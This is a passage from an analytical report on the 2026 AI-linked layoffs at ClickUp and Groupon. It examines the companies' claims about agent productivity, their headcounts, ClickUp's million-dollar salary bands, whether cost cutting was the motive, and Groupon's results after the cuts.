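Gaurav Agarwal, ClickUp's president and chief operating officer, gave Asplund an example in *Gaurav Agarwal, COO of ClickUp*, an interview for the research firm Sacra. When ClickUp analyzes its data and finds a bug, its system opens a pull request (a proposed code change that the company can accept or reject) on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. ClickUp does not allow agents to delete anything or merge code into the live product, so a person has to accept the change before it reaches customers.

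Every agent has a human owner responsible for making sure it works. ClickUp keeps an organization chart of its agents that shows their owners and what each agent costs to run. Evans found one that cost $9 per run, but wasn't worried because it rarely ran. Some employees own many agents. Westfield's *ClickUp Cuts Jobs and Dangles Huge Paychecks for Remaining Employees* reports that Andy Cabasso, a growth operations manager, told Business Insider he oversaw 37.

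### How much work the agents saved

Most figures on what these agents achieve come from ClickUp, which sells the same technology. It released its "Super Agents" to customers in late December 2025, after its own staff had used them for some months. By early January its marketing department had over 150 videos of employees building and using them, and Coleman wrote that the company used its internal efficiency gains as marketing material. Agarwal expects most of ClickUp's revenue to eventually come from the paid credits that customers' agents use. ClickUp therefore benefits when other companies believe that agents can do a large share of their work.

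That doesn't make the figures false, and ClickUp's employees should be better than most at finding good uses for its product. But some of the numbers are less impressive than they look. Coleman's most striking example is that the number of people needed to produce articles for search engines fell from 75 to 8. But ClickUp put the time saved at 675 hours a month, which is the work of roughly four full-time employees, or about ten hours for each of the 67 people no longer needed. The team publishes 150 posts a month, so 75 people would have produced only two each. They may have been freelancers, or 75 may be an estimate of how many people the current volume would have required.

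The total for the webinar agent is also hard to explain. ClickUp credited it with 533 completed jobs and 771 hours saved. If it saves three to four hours on each of six webinars a month, saving 771 hours would take more than two and a half years, but ClickUp only introduced Super Agents internally in the fall of 2025. The total must include other work, perhaps work that nobody would have done without the agent. In technical support, agents closed 1,551 old bug reports on their own, though some of those bugs may not have been fixed.

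Agarwal said that an analyst used to complete three or four analyses a week and that ClickUp was now doing close to 600. Because the first number is for one person and the second is for the whole company, the gain depends on how many analysts ClickUp had. Agarwal was more cautious about money, saying that a company might be able to show that AI had cut the time to set up a new customer from 30 days to 22, but could not immediately say how much revenue this had brought in.

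Lazzaro cited less favorable evidence from Mercor, a company that works on training AI. Its researchers tested agents based on leading models on 480 workplace tasks, and every agent failed most of them. The study dates from 2026, but models have improved so quickly that results even a few months old may be out of date. ClickUp's agents also had an easier job in some ways, because many repeated one narrow process and had an owner to correct them. An agent can save time under those conditions even if it cannot do a whole job alone.

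After the layoffs, Evans told Temkin that ClickUp was seeing and measuring productivity gains from its agents (*What ClickUp's mass layoff tells us about the future of work*, 2026). The company was tracking "value created and time saved", he wrote, instead of how much AI its employees used. This is sensible because an employee can use a lot of AI without achieving anything. Temkin's article gives no results, but it reports that ClickUp planned to build the measurements into a product. Jungco pointed out that cutting staff lowers costs quickly but does not show that AI has improved the work (*ClickUp Cuts 22% of Staff as CEO Pushes AI-First '100x Org' Model*, 2026).

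Coleman's department judged every agent by its effect on the "output-to-headcount ratio", which rises when the same people produce more or when fewer people produce the same amount. In April, five weeks before ClickUp announced the layoffs, Coleman stressed the first possibility, writing that the department had changed with "the people we already employed".

### The 100x organization

In the X post announcing the cut, Evans claimed that the business was at its strongest and that most of the savings would go to the employees who stayed, with salaries of up to a million dollars. His goal was a "100x organization", in which employees would multiply their output by directing AI agents. He argued that ClickUp had to rebuild its existing systems to reach this goal, rather than gradually improve them.

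Evans expected the company to need three kinds of employee. One group, "builders", consists of engineers and product managers, who decide what the software should do. According to The Next Web, Evans wrote that the best engineers now direct agents that write code instead of writing it themselves, and that their value lies in judging the results. He also expected product management and design to merge, partly because an agent could now carry out and analyze user research on request.

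"System managers" automate their own jobs and then look after the systems they have built. Young and Cabasso already partly fitted this description. "Front-liners" work with customers. Evans wanted them to spend nearly all their time in meetings, with the work around the meetings fully automated. He thought that human contact would become more valuable as AI produced more of the world's messages, and that it was therefore the one bottleneck a company should not try to remove.

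Evans argued that AI makes the best engineers far more productive, but that everyone else using AI slows those engineers down. This explains why he might want fewer engineers even if AI made each one faster. Some companies were celebrating a 500% rise in pull requests, but Evans thought they were measuring volume, and that more code simply created another bottleneck. Someone still has to decide whether each change is worth making and whether it works, and agents can write changes much faster than people can check them. If weaker engineers use AI to produce many mediocre changes, the best engineers have to spend their time reviewing them.

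This is a plausible account of how a software team could get slower by producing more. ClickUp doesn't let agents merge code, so human review is a limit there. But a company could also respond by accepting fewer changes or training more people to review them. Layoffs help only if the company can tell which engineers are creating the extra work and doesn't lose good reviewers too. Evans's distinction between volume and results also applies to ClickUp's own figures, such as 150 blog posts a month or 600 analyses a week. Agarwal answered that the analyses help the company spot problems before they grow.

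ClickUp has reported gains close to 100x, but only for single tasks. It said that market research that used to take one to two weeks now takes about 45 minutes. In working hours, that is about 50 to 100 times as fast. But a job contains many tasks, and the ones that don't get faster limit the overall gain. If an employee spends half the week on research and half on other work, making the research instant would let them do at most twice as much of both. A front-liner who now spends a third of the week with customers could at most triple the number of meetings, even if all their other work were automated.

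A builder or system manager might do better, because hundreds of colleagues can use a good system without its builder working longer hours. So 100x could reasonably describe what a few people achieve, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the whole company.

ClickUp also still had some way to go in rebuilding itself. In April, Coleman's department had a list of 230 AI workflows, 169 of them live. It used AI to assess them and found that most teams had automated their work only up to the point where another team's began. Agarwal told Asplund that employees had each been building their own versions of the same process, and that ClickUp was beginning to replace these with one approved workflow per department. In customer support, for example, that meant splitting the work into jobs such as sorting and answering requests, and designing a process for each. Evans gave this reorganization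 as the reason for the new structure, but the company was still carrying it out after many of its agents were in use.

Evans promised that people who automate their jobs with AI "will always have a job". Temkin questioned this, because ClickUp will need fewer and fewer people if AI keeps taking over tasks. If everyone oversaw 37 agents, as Cabasso did, about 80 people could oversee all 3,000. The actual number could differ, because some agents need much more attention than others and ClickUp could keep building new ones. But Evans can keep his promise only if ClickUp finds enough useful work for the people who have automated their old jobs.

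### How many people lost their jobs

Evans gave the size of the cut as a percentage, so the number of people depends on how many ClickUp employed beforehand.

| Staff before the cut | Where the number comes from | 22% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | Lazzaro, three days before the cut | 286 |
| About 1,000 | 3,000 agents at three per employee | About 220 |
| 1,500 | Jobbi's unexplained estimate | 330 |

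The first figure is the best sourced. Lazzaro interviewed Evans and gave 1,300 as the current number of employees. *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce and Dangles $1 Million Salaries* (Carey, 2026) reported that ClickUp had laid off "roughly 286" people. This is exactly 22% of 1,300, so it is probably a calculation rather than a separate count. Since both the headcount and the percentage are rounded, the true number could be from about 270 to 300.

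The lower figure has some support from a former employee, who wrote in an anonymous review on the Glassdoor page *Ambitious culture overshadowed by constant layoffs* (2026) that ClickUp had laid off "over 220" people. The reviewer may have known the number or worked it out from a headcount of 1,000. Westfield put the headcount at "over 1,000", but took this from a 2023 company blog post.

The ratio of three agents to one employee is a poor basis for an estimate. Lazzaro called it rough, and 3,000 agents for 1,300 employees is only 2.3 each. The ratio is almost exactly right for the about 1,014 employees who would have remained after the cut, but that may be a coincidence.

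California generally requires larger employers to notify the state when they lay off 50 or more people at one site. California EDD (2026), the state's employment department, lists no notice from ClickUp under that name or its legal name, Mango Technologies, among those it received from April 30 to June 30. ClickUp is based in San Diego, but many of the people it laid off may have worked elsewhere, so the missing notice is weak evidence of how many people it laid off in total.

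### Which teams, and what staff said

Groupon named the departments it was cutting and gave investors an estimate of the cost. The reports on ClickUp by The Next Web, Temkin and Jungco do not break its cut down by team or describe the severance terms. Evans said that the use of AI had reduced the need for certain roles, according to Entrepreneur's *This $4 Billion Startup Just Laid Off 22% of Employees*. Without a breakdown by team, readers cannot check whether ClickUp cut the jobs its agents had taken over. Evans's explanation would be more convincing if most of the cuts were in marketing and support, where ClickUp had published its largest savings, than if they were spread evenly.

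In a May 28 review, the former employee who gave the figure of 220 wrote that the people laid off had helped "scale the platform, support customers, and build the company". This suggests that the layoffs included people who worked with customers, though Evans wanted to keep human contact with customers. Support staff who mainly answer written requests may not be front-liners in his sense, however, since he described that job as almost entirely meetings.

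The same reviewer agreed with Evans that the company was not collapsing, but called the layoffs a deliberate financial decision. The reviewer wrote that after an earlier round of layoffs, ClickUp had assured employees there would never be another. The reviewer, who had recently been recognized as a valued member of the team, warned remaining employees that good performance would not protect them. This doesn't directly contradict Evans's promise to people who automate their jobs, since the reviewer did not say whether they had automated theirs.

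A sales operations analyst, writing on the day of the announcement, praised the culture and benefits but complained of "constant rolling layoffs" that hit different teams every month or so. The analyst believed ClickUp wanted to take back departing employees' stock options and offer them to new hires. No other source here supports that motive, and someone in that job would not necessarily know it. If the smaller layoffs happened, the 22% cut was less sudden than Evans's post suggested. A reviewer who gave ClickUp five stars on June 2 enjoyed working with "brilliant people" but said the leadership seemed either lost or constantly changing.

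## Was ClickUp's cut about costs?

The former employee who called the layoffs a financial decision was contradicting Evans, who had written on X, "This wasn't about cutting costs." In the same post, Evans promised that "most savings from this change will flow directly back into the people who stay" and announced "million-dollar salary bands" for employees who achieved outsized results with AI.

Evans may have meant that ClickUp's total spending would not fall, because the money would go to other employees. He may have meant that saving money was not his reason for the layoffs, even if they saved some. Or he may have meant that ClickUp was not in financial trouble. Press reports did not clearly separate these claims. Outlook Business contrasted the layoffs with a response to "financial pressure", while HRKatha's *ClickUp layoffs spark debate as CEO pushes '100x organisation' vision* (2026)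 reported that Evans had denied both financial stress and a need to cut expenses.

Payroll records from before and after the layoffs would show whether spending fell, and ClickUp's profit and cash would show whether it was in financial trouble. The motive is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the planning documents for the cut, which would show whether managers started from a list of tasks that agents had taken over or from a sum they wanted to save. ClickUp has published none of this.

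A company's financial health doesn't determine whether its layoffs reduce its total spending. A healthy company can lay people off to become more profitable, and a struggling one can spend all the money it saves. The Next Web noted that Meta cut 8,000 jobs in the same week as ClickUp despite record revenue.

### The million-dollar salary bands

Evans promised to pay some people, whatever their level, outside the usual salary bands (the range of pay a company allows for each level of job). According to The Next Web, the new bands would reach $1 million a year in cash, and nearly anyone at ClickUp could qualify by creating or managing AI systems with "100x impact". Private technology companies often pay partly in shares or options, which use up no cash, so a cash salary is a more expensive promise.

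But $1 million is only the top of the range. Jan Hendrik von Ahlen, co-founder of the recruiting site JobLeads, told SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that a handful of exceptional employees, if any, would reach it. A pay band costs ClickUp nothing until it pays someone more, so announcing one is weak evidence that the savings will go back to staff.

ClickUp already rewarded employees for using AI well. Before the layoffs, Evans told Lazzaro that the company raised people's pay when they made a workflow ten times as productive. Asked how often this had happened, a ClickUp representative described a program of monthly awards that include shares. ClickUp had given about five awards a month since 2022, and in the past year it had begun to favor people who used AI to get outsized results. The representative did not say how many employees had received a raise.

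Evans defended the bands as a way to keep people. He reasoned that if the best employees produce 100 times as much, losing them would badly hurt a company, so it should try to keep them for decades. Ron Seifert, who advises on pay at the consulting firm Korn Ferry, told SHRM that raises after a layoff can also make sense as a way to keep people with rare skills.

This is a good argument for paying some employees more, but it doesn't explain why the money had to come from layoffs. If someone produced 100 times as much and ClickUp could sell the results, the extra revenue should easily cover a million-dollar salary. Funding the raises from other people's salaries makes more sense if the gains are smaller or take time to bring in money.

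### Would ClickUp spend less?

Evans promised to return "most" of the savings, which, taken literally, means that ClickUp would spend less on pay than before. He did not say how much the layoffs would save or when employees would receive their share, so any estimate rests on assumptions.

The table assumes that ClickUp cut between 220 and 286 people and returned 60% of the savings to staff. It also assumes that each new million-dollar earner had cost $200,000, so each raise would cost $800,000. One column uses a round $150,000 a year as the cost of each person laid off. The other uses $188,000, the median salary in ClickUp's job advertisements in November 2026, according to Jobmeerkat's *ClickUp*, a page on a job-listings site.

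| | $150,000 per person | $188,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| Saved each year | $33 million to $43 million | $41 million to $54 million |
| Returned to staff | $20 million to $26 million | $25 million to $32 million |
| Million-dollar earners this could fund | 25 to 32 | 31 to 40 |
| Kept by ClickUp | $13 million to $17 million | $17 million to $22 million |

The $188,000 figure is real, but it describes jobs ClickUp advertised six months later, not the people it laid off. Those jobs included senior AI developers and engineering managers, with salaries from $65,000 to $350,000. The people laid off may have earned less on average. But salaries leave out payroll taxes and benefits, which ClickUp also saves when someone leaves.

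On these assumptions, the returned savings could pay million-dollar salaries to only 3% or 4% of the remaining staff. The same money, shared equally, would give everyone who stayed a raise of about $25,000 to $32,000. Evans's wording allows either, but because he tied the savings to the new bands, a few dozen people could plausibly receive most of the money.

ClickUp would save less in the first year because it would have to pay severance. SiliconANGLE reported that in 2023 the company gave departing employees 12 weeks' pay and six months of insurance. If it offered the same terms in 2026, the 12 weeks' pay alone would use up 23% of the first year's savings, or about $8 million to $10 million, assuming $150,000 per person.

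The agents also cost money to run. The only figure Evans gave Lazzaro was $9 per run, for a single agent. In the cheaper version of the example, ClickUp would keep $13 million to $17 million. Its 3,000 agents would use that up if they cost an average of $12 to $16 a day each, which an agent at $9 per run would reach by running once or twice a day. Most agents probably cost much less, since Evans picked this one out as something to watch. Many were also running before the layoffs, so only the increase in their cost should count against the savings.

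ClickUp's total spending could therefore stay level if it greatly expanded its use of agents or hired more people. The claim "not about cutting costs" would then be true of the company's budget. But money spent on running more agents would not go to "the people who stay", so it could not count toward Evans's promise to them.

### Was ClickUp in financial trouble?

ClickUp's sales growth suggests that the cut wasn't about costs. In September, Evans told Axios (2025) that the company had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, which is what its current subscriptions would bring in over a year. GetLatka's *ClickUp Revenue*, a history compiled by a site that interviews software founders, puts the figure at about $80 million in November 2021, an estimate Evans called "close" at the time. Revenue had nearly quadrupled in less than four years.

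Growth may have slowed since. GetLatka estimated recurring revenue of $278.5 million in October 2024, which would mean growth of only about 8% in the next eleven months. That estimate did not come from ClickUp and could easily be wrong. But in a press release of February 4, ClickUp (2026) was still announcing that it had passed $300 million, and it had given no newer figure by the time GetLatka updated its page in August. Agarwal said in the same release that most companies level off at this stage and that ClickUp was "choosing re-acceleration", which implies that its growth had slowed.

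In September 2025, ClickUp reported more than 800,000 new teams signing up each month, with growth reaching 145% a year. This need not mean a large rise in revenue, because most teams use the free version. In 2021, only 85,000 of its 800,000 teams paid, or about 11%.

These figures don't show whether ClickUp makes a profit. It has not sold shares at a newly agreed valuation since 2021, so it may be close to breaking even or still spending the money it raised then. Either way, the available evidence is more consistent with Evans's statement that the business was strong than with a crisis.

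### Was saving money the motive?

Evans presented the layoffs as a choice made from strength. According to Outlook Business, he said he wanted to act before market forces made him, and warned that companies that waited would have change imposed on them. This is a reason to restructure early, but saving money could also have been a motive. A chief executive who expects lower revenue or tougher competition has good reason to cut costs while the company is still doing well.

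ClickUp's history is a more direct reason for doubt. When the company laid off about 60 people in 2022, it described the cuts as a step toward profitability, and in 2023 Evans spoke openly of moving support jobs to cheaper regions. Tarry Singh runs Real AI, a firm that advises companies on AI agents. The day after the 2026 announcement, he argued in *The Death of Old SaaS Is Not a Victory Speech* that ClickUp had now made three rounds of cuts, with a grander explanation each time.

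The earlier rounds show that ClickUp's management was willing to cut jobs to save money, but not that it was doing so again in 2026, because the agents that Evans credited that year did not exist in 2022 or 2023. Evans did not hide a cost motive in 2023, which counts slightly in his favor. But he had more reason to avoid mentioning one in 2026, when ClickUp was selling agents and talk of a tight budget would have been poor advertising.

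GetLatka lists about 1,000 employees at ClickUp after the cut, down from a peak of about 2,000 in September 2024. If that peak is right, ClickUp had already lost around 700 people before the May announcement, many of them probably before it fully committed to agents in January. That would fit the sales operations analyst's complaint about rolling layoffs, and would suggest that ClickUp was shrinking for reasons other than its new agents. But GetLatka gives no source for the peak, and other estimates of ClickUp's earlier headcount are much lower.

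Software companies were also under pressure from investors. Tarry Singh cited an estimate that the sector lost about $2 trillion in market value between mid-January and mid-February 2026, as investors worried that AI agents would replace some of its products. Many software companies charge by the seat, meaning for each employee who uses the product. If agents let a customer employ fewer people, it needs fewer seats. A ClickUp customer that followed Evans's example by cutting 22% of its staff might pay for 22% fewer seats.

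The pressure continued through the end of November, when *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) described the software sector as "battered". ClickUp was not publicly traded, but investors would compare it with listed companies if it wanted to raise money or go public.

Evans told Axios in September 2025 that a stock-market listing was on the company's radar. The Information reported that all three speakers on a panel agreed that companies now had to be profitable to list, or even to raise late-stage private funding. In the cheaper version of the example, the savings that ClickUp kept would equal about 4% to 6% of its recurring revenue, which could matter a great deal to a company near break-even.

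The $4 billion valuation adds to the pressure. It was about 50 times ClickUp's recurring revenue in 2021 and is about 13 times the $300 million reported in 2025. Revenue growth has justified much of that price, but investors would still want a listing to value ClickUp at more than $4 billion, and higher profits would help. Evans would benefit too, because he holds a large stake, which he acquired partly by lending the company $2.5 million of his own money in its early years.

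All this shows that ClickUp had reasons to save money, but it doesn't show that Evans acted on them. Almost any company preparing for a listing has the same reasons. The strongest evidence for his account would be ClickUp spending most of the savings on its remaining staff, because a company that mainly wanted higher profits would have little reason to do that.

Within four days of the announcement, ClickUp told Temkin that it was not using unproven AI as an excuse to cut jobs. Evans said the company was measuring the agents' gains, which answers the suspicion that the agents don't work but not the question about costs. The more time agents save, the more a company can save on salaries, so effective agents strengthen the financial case for layoffs.

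### What critics and supporters argued

Tarry Singh's main objection was to the product. He had used ClickUp and found it far too complicated because it tried to do the work of several rival tools. He thought this was the company's real problem and that agents would not fix it. He also described a possible downward spiral, in which a software company sells fewer seats, lays people off to protect its profits, and then loses more customers because it has too few people to improve the product.

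The spiral depends on ClickUp losing paying seats, and he offered no evidence of such losses. His experience of the software is one user's opinion, but it is a fair reason to ask whether faster development would help if the product already has too many features. His firm sells advice on deploying agents, and he expected them to change how companies build software, but he did not expect the 100x organization to work as Evans described it.

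Von Ahlen was more concerned with the employees who stayed. He told SHRM that people who survive a layoff usually become less productive, because they have more work, trust the company less and fear being next. A raise might help for a while, but he thought it would be "bittersweet" if it was linked to colleagues' dismissals. Those who missed out might also resent the people who got the largest raises. If he is right, ClickUp could lose some of the productivity it gains from its agents. The risk is greatest if the money goes to a few dozen people, which is also how the million-dollar bands would be most likely to work.

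Carey worried that the system would turn work at ClickUp into a permanent race, because an employee who earns a very high salary by outperforming the technology has to keep outperforming it as it improves. The objection is strongest if ClickUp raises its standard for "100x impact" whenever its agents improve. It would be weaker if the company kept paying people for systems they had already built, as Evans's wish to retain them for decades might suggest.

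HRKatha also summarized the online debate. Some critics feared that relying on AI would leave ClickUp with a poorer understanding of its customers, and were unconvinced by Evans's claim that agents could take over user research. Others asked how fewer employees would improve the product. Supporters replied that companies that only add AI to their existing ways of working will fall behind those that reorganize around it.

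The supporters could be right that ClickUp will work better with a new structure even if the layoffs were partly about money, since a company can adopt a better structure for financial reasons. Their argument does less to justify the size of the cut, because ClickUp could have reorganized and kept more of its staff, especially if it was as strong as Evans said.

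## What happened at both companies, June to December 2026

Outsiders can check some of Groupon's May promises against its quarterly results, but ClickUp's record since the layoffs is much harder to follow.

### Groupon's second quarter

Groupon missed its own sales forecast for April to June. It reported that billings and revenue both fell 1% from a year earlier, to $414 million and $124.7 million. Analysts had expected revenue of $127.4 million, according to Associated Press' *Groupon Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA fell from $15.6 million to $14.8 million, near the top of the forecast range of $13 million to $15 million. That figure excludes $3.2 million in restructuring charges. If Groupon had included them, as it did the severance in the first quarter, adjusted EBITDA would have been $11.7 million, below the range.

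Under standard accounting rules, Groupon went from a $20.6 million profit on continuing operations to a $1.5 million loss. The decline was less severe than it looks, because the 2025 quarter included large currency gains and a $10.7 million gain from selling a business. Without that sale and the restructuring charges, Groupon's operating profit was about $2.4 million in both quarters.

Groupon customers bought 8.5 million vouchers and other items, 7% fewer than a year earlier. Almost a third of the drop was in merchandise, which the company is scaling back. Purchases of local services and experiences fell 5%, but customers spent more on each one, so local billings were flat. The number of active customers rose 2%.

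Groupon also had slightly fewer small businesses on its North American marketplace than a year earlier, which it blamed on weak recruitment of new ones. The May layoffs can explain little of this decline, since Groupon announced them with only five weeks of the quarter left and the number of small businesses had already stopped growing. But salespeople sign up merchants, so Groupon was cutting its sales team when it needed to sign up more merchants.

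### How far the cuts had got

In August, Groupon said the cuts were "on track" and kept all its May estimates.

| May plan or target | Position in early August |
|---|---|
| Cut up to 400 positions, most by the end of September | "On track", with the same deadline |
| Restructuring charge of $7 million to $13 million | $3.2 million recorded by the end of June |
| Annualized savings of $20 million to $25 million | Estimate unchanged |
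| Adjusted EBITDA of $75 million to $80 million in 2026 | $27.6 million earned in the first half |
| Voice agents to arrange most meetings with new merchants by the end of 2026 | Not mentioned in the shareholder letter |

The $3.2 million charge gives a rough estimate of how many positions Groupon had cut by the end of June. At the $17,500 to $32,500 per position implied by the May estimates, it would cover about 100 to 180. The true number could be higher if many contractors left without severance, or lower if Groupon recorded some severance before people left.

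The sales team shrank from 643 people to 553 during the quarter, a drop of 14%. Groupon had expanded it from 560 to 634 in the last quarter of 2025 while reducing its other staff. The cut returned the team to almost its June 2025 size of 556. AI may have made the new salespeople unnecessary, or they may not have brought in enough merchants to justify their pay. The weak recruitment of merchants fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

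The savings had barely started to show in the second quarter, because for much of that time Groupon was still paying most of the people it planned to lay off. Its selling and administrative costs, excluding share-based pay and depreciation, were $57.2 million. That was 4% less than a year earlier but about the same as in the first quarter of 2026, excluding that quarter's severance. Once the layoffs are complete, these costs should be $5 million to $6 million lower each quarter, before Groupon reinvests any of the savings.

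Groupon's management told investors in September that it would reinvest half of the annualized savings and that the rest would come through the following year, according to Quartr's *Groupon (GRPN) Investor update summary* (2026). Groupon would then keep $10 million to $12.5 million a year, which supports reading its May estimates as $7.5 million for 2027 on top of the $5 million for 2026.

Groupon had not announced a second phase of layoffs by August but was still considering one, according to Quartr's *Groupon (GRPN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

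### What Foundry had achieved

Groupon told shareholders it was "extremely pleased" with Project Foundry after just over four months, though it admitted progress was uneven across the company. It gave more numbers than in May, but most were hard to interpret.

Groupon's claim most relevant to the layoffs concerned customer support, one of the departments it was cutting. The company said AI was resolving the "large majority" of support contacts on its own, about three times as fast as at the start of the year. If so, AI had taken over a large part of the work that people used to do. But Groupon did not give the exact share or say what it had been before Foundry, and the company had been automating its support for more than a decade. It also didn't explain what counts as resolved, so the figures could treat a customer who gave up on a refund after talking to an AI agent the same as one who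 got the money back.

Groupon also said that output per developer had more than doubled in six months, but it did not define output. If it counted code changes, the figure would have the weakness Evans saw in other companies' pull-request numbers, since more code is not necessarily better software. The average can also rise without anyone working faster. Suppose half of a team's developers complete three features a month each and the other half complete one each, for an average of two. If the slower half leaves, the average rises to three, but the team completes fewer features in total. Groupon was cutting software engineers during part of this period, so some of the gain could have come from slower developers leaving.

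Groupon was using AI to build and adjust tens of thousands of marketing campaigns aimed at small local areas. It argued that no human team could work at that scale, which is probably true. If so, AI was mostly doing work that Groupon had never paid people to do, and the campaigns are weak evidence that it needed fewer employees. Groupon spent 5% more on marketing than a year earlier while its revenue fell, though the campaigns may have stopped revenue from falling further.

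Groupon's revenue from unpaid channels, such as search results, returned to growth in the second quarter and grew by at least 10% in July. Groupon credited the local pages and review summaries it had produced with AI. Its new web platform probably helped too. Groupon warned that this revenue was volatile and that it still had to regain some local search rankings.

Groupon also earned much more revenue per message from its emails and other messages to customers. But it was sending fewer of them, and a company can raise that average by dropping its least effective messages. Total revenue from these messages in North America did not start growing until June.

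Groupon also reported gains in speed, which Šenkypl had given as Foundry's main purpose. It said that one team could now turn what it learned from customers in the morning into a new feature the same day, which used to take months. The company had been moving its website and app to a new platform for three years, with uneven progress, and said that building with AI had sped this up. It expected to finish by the end of September. A finished platform would be useful evidence of faster work because outsiders could see it, but they couldn't tell how long the move would have taken without AI.

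Groupon did not report how many meetings its voice agents had arranged or how many merchants had signed up as a result. It also kept its warning that its statements about AI might turn out to lack adequate evidence.

### New managers and new products

Aditya Rajkumar started as chief operating officer in early August, as planned. Mark Marge joined the same week as vice president of marketplace strategy and operations. Groupon hoped they would improve its supply of deals in North America, city by city and category by category. It admitted the supply was behind its expectations, and it evidently did not think AI agents alone would fix the problem.

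In September, Groupon (2026) released its AI Builder Pack, which opens its marketplace to outside developers, creators and AI agents. An independent developer could, for example, build an assistant that finds local deals through Groupon. The release continued the plan Šenkypl had set out in March to prepare the marketplace for customers' agents.

On October 15, Groupon relaunched LivingSocial, another deals site it owns, as a marketplace designed mainly for AI agents (Groupon, 2026). It called the site its "lab for agentic commerce", where businesses that sell experiences can prepare for customers who shop through an agent. Using a smaller brand lets Groupon experiment without risking its main site. Both projects are attempts to win new sales, so their success would not show that Groupon could do its existing work with fewer people.

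### The third quarter and the share price

Groupon forecast in August that billings would grow 4% to 6% in the third quarter and that adjusted EBITDA would reach $19 million to $21 million, up from $17.5 million a year earlier. Growth had already picked up to a mid-single-digit rate in July.

The full-year forecast was more ambitious. It required $47 million to $52 million of adjusted EBITDA in the second half, compared with $38 million a year earlier. The layoffs were supposed to add only about $5 million after reinvestment, so about $4 million to $9 million of the increase had to come from elsewhere. Revenue had to grow by 6% to 10% after a flat first half. Groupon expected easier comparisons with the previous year to help most, followed by more marketing and then its strategic projects, many of which rely on AI. It acknowledged that the forecast required faster growth than it was achieving.

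Groupon scheduled its third-quarter results for November 9 and an investor call for the next morning, according to IT Business Net's *Groupon Announces Date for Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). According to Quartr's one-line summary of the quarter, billings grew, but spending on marketing and on trust in the marketplace put pressure on profit. The growth is an improvement on the second quarter. The summary contains no figures, so it does not establish whether Groupon met its forecast, how many of the 400 positions it had cut, what the layoffs had cost in total or whether it had approved a second phase. The August figures are therefore the latest that can be compared in detail with the May plan.

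Groupon's shares rose sharply after the May layoff filing, then lost about half of that gain in August. They had closed at $18.93 before the filing. By August 3, three days before the second-quarter results, they had reached $27.65 (FinancialContent, *Groupon, Inc*, 2026). On August 10 they were down to $23.09 (Hupp, *Groupon (NASDAQ:GRPN) Shares Down 7.8%*, 2026).

In early November, shortly before the third-quarter results, Groupon's shares closed at $15.50 and then recovered to about $17, according to Jones (2026) in *Groupon (NASDAQ:GRPN) Shares Climb 11.8%*. The $15.50 close was 18% below the price before the filing. Analysts disagreed widely about the company's value. Northland Securities set a target of $30 a share in August, and Goldman Sachs set one of $16 in October. As in May, many things besides the layoffs could have moved the share price.

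### ClickUp after the layoffs

ClickUp was recruiting again by November. Its openings on Jobmeerkat for senior AI developers fit Evans's plan to rebuild the company around people who can direct AI systems. The openings do not show whether ClickUp was refilling the jobs it had cut, because the reports on the layoffs gave no breakdown of those jobs. They also do not show whether the workforce was growing, since a company can advertise jobs to replace people who leave.

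The highest salary in those advertisements was $350,000, far below the million dollars Evans had promised to exceptional employees. This doesn't show that he broke the promise, because the new salary bands were for people who had already achieved outsized results with AI at ClickUp, and the company would have little reason to offer such pay to an outside applicant. To check the promise, outsiders would need to know how many people had moved into the new bands and how much more they earned, but ClickUp is a private company and does not have to publish those figures.

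GetLatka's August estimate of about 1,000 employees is close to what a 22% cut would have left. It does not suggest another large round of layoffs by then, but it is too rough to rule out smaller ones. The site had no revenue figure from after the layoffs. Neither the job advertisements nor GetLatka's estimates show whether anyone received a million-dollar salary, whether ClickUp's service got better or worse, or whether its agents took over the work of the people who left.

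Better financial results would not answer the last question either. ClickUp sells agents to other companies, so its revenue could rise because customers want the product, even if its own agents had replaced few employees. Poor service might also take months to reduce revenue, because customers who have paid for a year have little reason to cancel before it ends.

### Why results alone cannot show that AI replaced the work

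A company's payroll falls after a layoff whether or not AI takes over the work. The remaining employees may work longer hours, the company may hire contractors, or some of the work may stop. Each of these can produce the same savings in the accounts, at least for a while.

Sales are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 salespeople sign up 1,000 merchants a month, and after a 14% cut the remaining 86 still sign up 1,000, an average of 16% more each. AI agents might have found better merchants for them to call, but the company might also have laid off its least productive salespeople or spent more on advertising to attract merchants. If sign-ups fell instead, that would not prove that the agents had failed, because demand might have weakened for everyone.

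The effects of a layoff can also take time to appear. Groupon can keep selling vouchers for merchants that its former salespeople signed up, so losing those salespeople might hurt its sales only after some of the merchants leave. Groupon said it had fixed or removed hundreds of poor deals with the help of AI, which might reduce sales at first but increase them later if customers come to trust the site.

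Stronger evidence would come from tracking a particular task before and after the change. For Groupon's voice agents, that would mean counting meetings, sign-ups and the new merchants still selling vouchers months later. The company could compare these counts with those for salespeople calling similar businesses during the same weeks, so that the weather, the season and the economy affected both groups equally. For customer support, it could count how many customers came back with the same problem after an AI agent had closed their case.

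Groupon's international business might offer another comparison. Because of the consultations in Europe, the company may have introduced the same AI tools in several countries but cut jobs later in some of them. If service and sales held up equally well in the countries where staff had already left, that would suggest the tools were doing the work of the staff who had left. The comparison would have to allow for earlier trends, because local sales outside North America were already growing faster than those in North America before Groupon announced the May layoffs. In the second quarter, they grew 5%, excluding the gift-card business Giftcloud, while North American local sales fell 1%.

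## How other companies explained similar cuts, July to December 2026

On July 22, two months after ClickUp's layoffs, its direct competitor Monday.com announced that it would lay off about 620 people, or 20% of its staff, nearly the same proportion as ClickUp. The Israeli company's shares are listed in the United States, so it gave investors an estimate of the cost, which ClickUp has not done.

*'Painful Decision'* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Monday.com put the net charge at $45 million to $55 million. Severance and benefits account for $30 million to $35 million, or roughly $48,000 to $56,000 per person, about twice what Groupon expected to pay per position. Another $30 million to $35 million is for writing down the value of offices, and about $15 million in share-based pay credits offsets part of the total. Monday.com planned to keep hiring in "key strategic areas" throughout 2026. But its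 workforce will probably stay smaller for some time, because a company that expected to return to its old size soon would have less reason to write down its offices.

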